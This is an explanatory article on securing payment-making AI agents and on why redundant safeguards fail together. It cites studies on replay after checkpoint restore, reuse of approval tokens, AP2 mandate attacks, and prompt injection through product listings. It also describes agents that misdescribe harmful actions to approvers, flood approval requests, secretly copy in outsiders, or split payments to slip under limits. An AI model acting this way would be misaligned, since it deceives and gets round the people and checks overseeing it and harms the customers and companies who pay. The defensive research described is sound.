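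The method assumes that a retry carries the same key as the original. A conventional program can ensure this by saving the key before it sends the request. But a restored language model rewrites the request from scratch, perhaps in different words or with a new reference number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the request can change even with random sampling turned off, because rounding differences in the hardware can alter the output. A server that recognises only identical repeats then treats the changed request as new.

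### The $500 transfer

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the $500 again with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so it pays again. Both payments look normal in the bank's records, and Bob can crash the agent again to get another $500.

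The test ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. A simulated bank checked for duplicate payments by reference number. All 10 runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The sample is small, but the difference leaves little doubt that restoring the checkpoint caused the duplicate payments.

The attack worked because the model chose the reference number. If the refund company's gateway instead derived the key from the order number, the restored agent's request would carry the same key however it was worded, and the payment provider would recognise the repeat. Repeats are harder to identify in general payments, because a user may want to send Bob $500 twice. The restored agent might also ask for $320 where it first asked for $340, so the provider should refuse any request that reuses a key with different contents.

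### Used approvals that become available again

The second attack in the paper requires a dishonest employee. A manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent still has the token but no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

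When the simulated approval service checked only the token's signature, it accepted the used token in both trials. Two trials would normally be weak evidence, but a signature check alone cannot detect reuse. When the service kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. Naming the first customer in the token would also have protected the second customer.

The record of used approvals also has to survive a restore from backup. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database. If the refund company restored its list of used approvals from last night's backup, every approval used today would look unused.

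They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in every one, including duplicate charges and emails. No framework guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey relied mostly on public bug reports and documentation, but later tests support it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested whether seven approval mechanisms in agent frameworks were single-use. In five of them, an approval worked a second time after a rollback. The other two asked for a new approval for every call.

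The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If a request repeated a logged one, the agent would get the stored result. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the request until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence in the paper, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be deceived.

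### Why the order of saving and paying does not matter

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a double payment in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. The workflow paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint only after a step finished. The attacker controlled the receipt service and made it fail after the payment had gone through. LangGraph then resumed from a checkpoint saved after the user approved the payment but before the agent made it, so the agent paid again under the same approval.

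Saving a checkpoint sooner is not enough to make recovery reliable. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the checkpoint each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted before saving, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it saved before acting, because it resumed as if it had already acted. For the refund company, these errors would mean paying a customer twice or not at all. The rates are high because the experiment forced a failure at the worst moment, so they don't show how often these errors happen in practice.

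In a broader test of 1,735 task runs on five frameworks, a restored agent lost track of an outside effect in 2.3% of runs. Few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services, so agents that handle payments would probably do worse. In 67.7% of runs, replaying from the checkpoint changed the result in a way that mattered to the task. This supports Zheng and colleagues' argument that servers cannot rely on retries being identical.

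Idempotency keys can also fail to prevent a duplicate payment when the company doesn't know whether the first one succeeded. Suppose the gateway requests a $340 refund and the connection drops before the provider answers. If the company assumes the request failed and issues a replacement with a new key, the original may still go through, and the provider has no reason to connect the two. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the original approval reserved until the provider reports a final result. It allows a replacement only after the system has blocked the delayed request from taking effect and the provider has confirmed that the original did not go through.

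They tested this protection partly against the payment company Stripe. In 30 trials in which a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped, and 10 in which the system crashed and recovered, no payment went through twice. The protection depends on the provider supporting such checks, and an honest customer may have to wait while the outcome is unknown. In the strictest setting, where each action had to match an approved list exactly, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed was also 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points lower.

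### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

The customer who bought the coffee machine might also have used an AI agent. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let such agents pay without giving them unlimited use of a card. AP2 is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy or pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a Checkout Mandate to show the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart, and a Payment Mandate to show the payment companies that it may pay for that cart.

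If the customer is present, buying a $340 machine works roughly as follows.

1. The agent and the merchant put together a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed cart.
3. A screen that no language model controls, which AP2 calls a trusted surface, shows the details to the customer. If the customer approves, it signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the customer's card details. That company verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
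5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the hash with its own cart, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

If an attacker attached the Payment Mandate to a $3,400 cart, the hash would no longer match and verification would fail. But the hash would still match if someone submitted the same mandate for the same cart again.

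*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that version 0.1 did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. That version also left each company to ensure that a mandate reached the intended merchant when several merchants shared a payment processor. An agent that retries after an error can repeat a payment by accident, and an attacker can copy a mandate from a debugging log.

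The eBay team built a verifier that compares each mandate with the task, agent, merchant and action it was issued for, and accepts each mandate's nonce only once. They then tested the two checks separately.

| Checks | Same mandate, same purchase, sent again | Mandate sent to a different merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Context added | Accepted | Refused |
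| Single use added | Refused | Accepted |
| Context and single use added | Refused | Refused |

The single-use check does not stop a redirected mandate, because the mandate's first use may already be in the wrong place. With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack in the tests and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. The tests were a simulation with a mock merchant, and each check was bound to stop the attack it was designed for. They are better evidence that the checks add little delay than that real AP2 systems were vulnerable, since a company using version 0.1 could have added the checks itself.

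### The replay defences in version 0.2

Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The new version lets an agent buy when its user is absent. The user signs an "open" mandate with limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, and the agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for one purchase.

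AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes several defences against misuse of these mandates. An open mandate must name the agent's key, so someone who steals the mandate but not the key cannot use it. A closed mandate must contain a hash of the open mandate it relies on, which prevents an attacker from pairing it with a more permissive one. The merchant must also compare the hash in a Checkout Mandate with the latest version of the cart.

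Reuse of an open mandate is harder to prevent because the agent itself may be reusing it. Version 0.2 of AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing the previous attempt was rejected. But AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, and a compromised agent can ignore this rule. The payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to, so a second purchase could go through if they all skip the check. A restored agent could also break the rule by accident if its only record of the first purchase was in the state it lost.

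Some mandates are meant for repeated use, such as a monthly order with a total budget. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the verifier to track earlier uses so that it can enforce the limits. Kodathala and colleagues tested Google's reference code for version 0.2 and found that two payments, each within the budget, both passed unless the company using the code stored and added up earlier spending. Their attempts to change the payee or amount failed.

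### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

None of these defences covers what happens before anyone signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, and rated eight of them high in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that valid signatures do not ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent if an attacker has manipulated the information the agent used to build the cart. The mandates do not protect that information, which includes product listings, tool results and messages from other agents.

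Their scores put this kind of manipulation above replay:

score = (conventional severity + agent-specific risk) / 2 × 0.97

Each score averages the attack's conventional severity and its agent-specific score, both from 0 to 10, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Manipulating the agent's information gets (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which is high. Replaying a mandate with a single agent gets (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3, which is medium. Replay has the higher conventional severity, so the ranking depends on how much weight the agent-specific score deserves. Still, a record of used mandates stops most replays, while no comparable check can detect whether a product listing has misled an agent.

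In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), adding one sentence to a product description changed what an agent bought, even though the sentence contained no instruction, and the cart passed every AP2 check. On the model that AP2's sample agents use, three types of attack succeeded 90%, 56% and 73.3% of the time. On a model from another vendor, attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time. A defence that checked the structure of the transaction stopped two of the three types without false alarms.

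AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and relies on the user's limits to contain the damage. A $400 limit blocks a $3,400 purchase but doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong $340 coffee machine. If the user is present, they have another chance to notice the problem on the trusted surface, provided they read it and the problem is visible in the cart.

### Approving the exact action

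The refund company's manager has the same difficulty, because an approval protects the company only if the manager knows what it permits. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval should come from somewhere a compromised agent cannot reach and should cover exactly the action that follows. Similarly, European payment rules already require banks to tie a payment code to the amount and the payee.

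In an ordinary approval system, the agent might describe its own request, so the manager could read "refund $340 to the customer's card" even if the proposed call used someone else's card. The researchers' gateway, ASU, works differently.

1. The gateway receives the proposed call and converts it into a standard description with every detail, then computes its hash.
2. Trusted code writes the approval card from that description. If the card includes the agent's own explanation, it labels the explanation as untrusted.
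3. The approver's phone signs a challenge that covers the hash, a nonce and an identifier for this approval.
4. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored in step 1. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses.

The manager therefore approves one refund to one card, and the agent cannot change the card number afterwards. AP2 and a Microsoft design already bind approvals to particular actions, but many agent frameworks do not. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the approver had seen, one did so partly, and four allowed changes after approval.

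A set of 27,108 scripted trials compared ASU with weaker designs, using programs in place of human approvers. When the simulated approver was fairly attentive but the approval was not tied to an action, the agent could always change the details, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient. ASU blocked all three every time with the same approver.

Having trusted code write the card matters when the agent misdescribes the action it requests. In a separate test on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, agents described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. An approver program that compared what it was shown with the user's task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the card and 3% when trusted code did. Another program, which relied on the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, let through 54% with either card and 5% once the researchers removed the explanation.

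### Language models as approvers

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted card, and every model improved. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss as asked but secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved this from the agent's description but refused when the card listed both recipients.

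The low starting figure is partly a result of the test's design. In three of the eight kinds of attack, the agent's description contained no hint of the problem, so the models could not have caught those attacks and did not. The result is better evidence of what information approvers need than of how carefully these models review requests. Once the models had the card, adding or removing the agent's explanation barely changed their results, unlike those of the program that relied on the explanation.

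The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals came from an artificial feature of the test. The researchers had replaced message text with placeholders, which appeared on the card, and the models gave the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. A real refund card could cause similar refusals if it showed internal codes that the approver did not recognise.

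None of these experiments used human subjects. The simulated approvers missed problems at rates the researchers had assumed, and the language-model results may not carry over to people, who might read the card less carefully than the models did or notice something they missed.

### What did not help

Asking for approval on a separate phone added no measurable protection over showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. The two methods gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. But none of the experiments involved tampering with the computer's display, which is the main danger a separate phone guards against. The phone's signature also gives the company a record that outsiders can verify, a benefit the attack rates do not measure.

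The "allow similar" option saved a fairly attentive simulated approver from some mistakes by reducing the number of requests. But with a careless one, it raised the success rate of payment-redirection attacks from 30% to 70%, because a single bad approval also covered later payments.

ASU only partly solved approval flooding, in which an agent sends request after request until someone approves a bad one. Without limits the attack always succeeded against the simulated approver. ASU allows one open request per session, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in five and the agent gets three tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

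1 − 0.8³ = 49%

With 20 tries, it is 99%. None of the seven frameworks where the researchers could measure flooding limited the number of requests. In five of them, the model created 20 requests in a single turn.

Requesting approval less often might keep approvers more alert, but it also lets more actions through without review. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system required approval for every action and in 62% when it required none. When it required approval only for amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval.

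Approval also doesn't prevent actions that the policy allows without it. In the scripted trials, an agent that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded unless the policy limited the total. The refund agent could try the same with two refunds of $170, each below the $200 threshold. To stop this, the rule layer would have to count partial refunds on the same order. The company would also need a limit on total refunds to catch an agent that spread them over several orders.

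## Why do redundant safeguards fail together?

The usual argument for stacking checks multiplies their miss rates, which assumes that the checks fail independently. If the rule layer and the judge model each independently miss 10% of harmful refunds, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% get past both. A third independent check with the same miss rate lowers that to 0.1%. By this reasoning, a company could reach any level of safety by adding enough mediocre checks.

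The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes independence, and having two separate checks does not make them independent.

### The exact joint miss rate

For two checks with miss rates p1 and p2, the share of harmful cases that both let through is

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

where phi is the error correlation between them. This is the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds for any two checks. The first term is the multiplication argument, and the second corrects it for overlap. With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09, and a phi of 0.43 gives 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. Of 1,000 harmful refunds, 49 get through instead of 10. The second check still halves the misses, but independence would have cut them tenfold.

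Phi is easy to misread when one check is better than the other. Suppose the rule layer misses 10% and the judge model 2%, and the rule layer misses everything the judge model misses. The joint miss rate is then 2%, the same as the judge model's alone, so the rule layer adds nothing. Yet phi is again 0.43. Comparing the joint miss rate with the better check's miss rate is safer.

A company can measure the joint miss rate by running both checks on the same harmful cases. To be 99% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 460 representative cases with no joint misses. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability demanded of life-critical software, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent.

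### Hard cases are hard for every check

Much of the theory comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote among the results. Its advocates hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfect separation does not make the teams' mistakes unrelated.

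Imagine all the checks that competent teams might build from the refund company's brief. For any harmful refund, let θ be the share of those checks that would miss it, so that θ measures how hard the case is. Now pick two of the checks at random. On that one refund, they both miss with probability θ². The company doesn't know which refund will come next, so it has to average over all of them:

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

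If two checks failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance adds to that probability unless every case is equally hard. Some cases are nearly always harder than others, so separately built checks fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 90% of harmful refunds are crude, and a check misses each with probability 0.02. The other 10% are well disguised, and a check misses each with probability 0.82. Every check then has the familiar miss rate of 10%:

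- one check: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%
- two checks: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%
- three checks: 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 5.5%

It would take 12 such checks to get below the 1% that two independent ones would achieve.

In this example, a refund that the first check missed has an 82% chance of being one of the well-disguised ones. The second check therefore misses it with probability 68% rather than 10%, even though the checks exchange no information.

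Phi between any two of these checks is 0.64, but that alone doesn't determine how often all three miss together. If each check misses 10%, all three could jointly miss anything from 3.5% to 6.8%, depending on how much the pairwise overlaps coincide. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and worked with the whole distribution of difficulty instead.

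The result is an average over checks that teams might have built. A company's own two checks could overlap more or less than that average, so the company still has to test them.

### Checks that differ on purpose

The result assumes that both checks come from the same pool, so that a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the company builds its two checks by different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty for each case, and

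joint miss rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a variation of the example, 10% of harmful refunds use forged photos and another 10% use altered order records. Check A misses 82% of the forged photos and 2% of everything else. Check B misses 82% of the altered records and 2% of everything else. Each check still misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of harmful refunds get past both. That is about a third of the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and about a nineteenth of what the two similar checks missed.

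I chose those numbers to illustrate the point, and real systems rarely produce numbers like them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation from experimental data, it was positive in one experiment and negative in another, and the negative one was rather contrived. It is more useful to conclude only that the two methods have a lower expected joint miss rate than two checks from one pool with the same individual miss rates, as long as somewhat different cases are hard for each method.

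The condition that both methods have equal miss rates matters here, because a second method may differ from the first and still be so much worse that two checks built by the better method would miss less. The best pair can also be two methods that are mediocre alone but that each catch what the other misses. Ranking checks individually and choosing the top two can therefore fail to produce the best pair.

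### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

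The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed.

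In one of the extreme overlaps, a Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Several programmers made the same mistake. For instance, two of them tested for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 37 times and the other 231 times, including every case where the first failed. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

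Redundancy still helped a great deal. A majority vote among three of the programs failed on average on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some three-program systems did worse than some single programs, so the average gain does not guarantee that a particular system is better.

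The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One was that the experiment used classroom programmers and a casual process, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Another was that a UCLA experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

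Knight and Leveson's answer to the second objection is convincing. Independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, but the UCLA team had counted identical faults. Four of the 27 programs shared a mistake about comparing angles, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Other faults looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, yet still caused failures on the same inputs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence.

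Knight and Leveson's answer to the first objection is less complete. They point out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. This shows that the programs were not shoddy, but it doesn't show that a stricter process would leave the overlap in failures unchanged, and at the time nobody had run a controlled comparison. The experiment also covered only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for that problem.

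One of the critics argued that a vote fails only if the majority gives the same wrong answer, because differing wrong answers at least reveal a problem. This distinction matters for programs with many possible outputs. But when checks can only pass or refuse a refund, any two that miss a harmful one have both passed it, so their wrong answers always match.

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, they presumably have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

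### The beta factor

Safety engineers in the nuclear and process industries have the same problem with hardware. Two pressure sensors may both fail because the same technician miscalibrated them. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause (the bad calibration) from the coupling factor that spread it to both sensors (the technician). Common coupling factors include shared design, software, staff, procedures and location.

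Listing every shared cause is usually impractical, so engineers often sum them up in one number. The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose a plant has two emergency valves, either of which can stop the flow, and each is stuck 1% of the time. With a beta of 5%, the probability that both are stuck is about

(0.95 × 0.01)² + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.059%

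which is six times the 0.01% expected under independence. The second term, the shared cause, accounts for most of it. A third valve lowers the total only to 0.050%, because the shared cause disables that one too.

The answer is therefore only as accurate as the beta, and engineers have tended to choose it too low. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, derives beta from a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, which gives 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For shutdown valves they raised beta from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the risk in the example, to 0.13%. For certain equipment,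 the number of common-cause failures ranged from none at some installations to a great many at others.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every component or only one, so it can't represent a cause that disables two valves of three. Rausand also points out that people usually hold a component's total failure rate fixed when they use the model. If they lower beta to reflect better protection against shared causes, the calculated rate of independent failures rises by as much as the rate of shared-cause failures falls, even though the protection has presumably not caused any new failures.

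For rare failures, beta is nearly equal to phi. Equipment with a beta of 5% to 20% is therefore much closer to independence than two checks with a phi of 0.43. Those beta values come from years of records on valves and detectors, and an AI company has no reason to use them for a rule layer and a judge model.

### What voting can and cannot fix

So far, any one check could stop a harmful refund. The drawback is that any one check can also stop an honest one. If three independent checks each wrongly refuse 5% of honest refunds, together they refuse 14%. Requiring two of the three to agree before refusing cuts that to 0.7%, which makes voting attractive. But a majority vote is much more sensitive to hard cases. These are the miss rates if 10% of harmful refunds are well disguised, as in the earlier example:

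| Number of checks | Independent checks, majority vote | With hard cases, any check can refuse | With hard cases, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 9.6% |

When some cases are hard, three voters are barely better than one, and five are worse than three. Most checks miss a well-disguised refund, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. With very many voters, the system catches all the crude refunds and misses all the disguised ones, which brings the miss rate back to 10%.

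Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where the best number of programs was seven. They also proved that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single program if, for every input, no more than half of the programs that teams might write would fail. Even then, assuming that programs fail independently can be far too optimistic. In another of their examples, a single program failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Reducing that rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, while the formula that assumes independence gave five.

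Byzantine fault tolerance is a stronger kind of voting that lets n machines agree even if f of them behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending conflicting messages to different machines. It requires n to be at least 3f + 1, so four machines can tolerate one faulty member and seven can tolerate two. The group has to act on n − f answers, because the f faulty machines may never reply. But the f silent machines may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the answers received come from faulty machines. The other n − 2f answers, which are honest, must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f.

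The guarantee holds if no more than f machines are faulty. How likely that is depends on what the machines share. If each of four machines fails 1% of the time independently, two or more fail together about 0.06% of the time. If all four run the same software and a bug in it causes the failures, they fail together 1% of the time, and the three extra machines add no protection.

Redundant machines can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the company runs its judge model on four machines with a Byzantine protocol. An attacker who takes over one machine can't change the verdict. But a refund request that fools the model will fool it on all four machines, so they will agree to pay even though each one follows the protocol correctly.

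### An attacker chooses the case

All the averages above depend on the mix of cases, and an attacker can change the mix. With the two similar checks, the joint miss rate was 6.8% because only a tenth of harmful refunds were well disguised. An attacker who learns that the well-disguised ones get through will send only those. The joint miss rate then rises to 0.82², or 67%, even though the checks haven't changed and still perform the same on ordinary fraud.

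Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show that the protection redundancy gives depends on the kind of attack. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct traffic to the right addresses and were meant to keep the system working as long as one of them did. Attacking the buildings that house all 13, or guessing a well-chosen password for each, would take close to 13 times the effort of doing so for one. But if all the servers had the same software defect, an attacker who found it could get into all 13 with little more effort than getting into one.

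Littlewood and Strigini still see a use for probability against deliberate attacks, since defenders remain uncertain about what attackers know and will try next. They recommend measuring each safeguard against each type of attack separately instead of against an average mixture. Two checks together cannot miss more attacks of any one type than the better check misses alone. In the example with forged photos and altered records, for each type, one of the two checks misses only 2%, so together they miss at most 2% of any mixture. For the two similar checks, the limit is 82%. A deliberately different second check therefore helps even more against an attacker than against ordinary fraud.

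Even that limit is an average within each type, so an attacker can also search within a type for inputs that get past both checks. Check A misses 82% of forged photos and check B misses 2%, so about 1.6% get past both if their misses within that type are independent. Someone who tries 100 unrelated forgeries then has an 81% chance that at least one succeeds. If the checks always give the same verdict on the same input, the attacker can reuse a successful forgery until the company notices and fixes the gap.

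## How independent are the safeguards on today's AI systems?

The refund company can't use probability theory to work out how far its two checks overlap, but researchers have measured the overlap for similar pairs. The results are good for a rule layer paired with a judge model and much worse for two judge models.

### One rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. Each action had a label, and for 560 of them the label was "block". The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each check could return allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person.

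Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of harmful actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did (29 actions). The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% of harmful actions (seven) got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rule layer to Opus therefore helped far more than adding Haiku.

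The joint-miss formula gives an error correlation of 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and about zero for the rule layer and Opus. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge. Using a judge from another company made little difference. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of test actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

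### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

For the two pairs above:

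- Haiku and Opus: ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.3
- rule layer and Opus: ln(0.0125) / ln(√(0.134 × 0.105)) = 2.1

Two judges are equivalent to about one and a third independent ones. The rule layer and Opus are equivalent to slightly more than two independent safeguards, because seven actions got past both where independence predicts eight. That difference is well within chance, and the 95% interval for the pair runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang also formally tested whether the rule layer and the judges were independent, and the test did not establish that they were. The safest conclusion is that Yang found no correlation between them in this data.

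Like error correlation, this number is easy to misread when one check is much worse than the other. Suppose one check misses 50% of harmful actions, including the 5% that a second check misses. The first check adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports, next to each result, the value that complete overlap would give, which is 1.0 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

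### What each extra check adds

A correlated check is worth less than an independent one, but it is still worth something. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding a second check lowers the joint miss rate by

first check's miss rate × (1 − share of those misses that the second check also misses)

Opus missed 59 actions, a miss rate of 10.5%. Haiku caught 30 of those and missed the other 29, so adding it lowers the miss rate by 5.4 percentage points, or about half. The rule layer stopped 52 of the 59.

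Gains shrink quickly as similar checks accumulate. These are the numbers of harmful actions, out of 560, that got past each combination:

| Checks | Missed, if "review" counts as a catch | Missed, if "review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59 | 61 |
| Opus and Haiku | 29 | 35 |
| Opus, Haiku and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Three Claude models and the rule layer | 4 | 4 |
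| All five | 2 | 2 |

Sonnet stopped only three of the actions that had got past Opus and Haiku. The rule layer then stopped 22 of the 26 that remained.

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 harmful actions, so how much it adds depends on how one counts these escalations. If they count as catches, it missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the best judge in the study. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8%, about the same as Haiku and Opus. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, and each time counting escalations as catches favoured GPT-5.5. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show which count is right. In the refund system, an escalation is a catch if the manager refuses the refund. A manager who approves everything would turn every escalation into a miss, but a real manager would probably catch some harmful refunds and miss others.

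One check can also improve without making the whole system better. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting "review" as a miss). But the improved rule layer and any three of the judges together let through exactly the same actions as before. The judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, on the other hand, missed 86% of harmful actions but stopped a few that had got past three judges. A vendor who advertises a lower miss rate for one check has therefore not shown that a customer's whole system will miss less.

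### Where the rule layer did worse

Yang also developed the system that includes the rule layer, and the test actions came from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. On those two sets, the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the third, which covered cloud services and other areas the standard rules did not target, it missed 53%. That set contained only 87 harmful actions, too few to show whether the rule layer still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other. Even if it did, an independent check that misses half of all harmful actions lets through half of those the other check misses.

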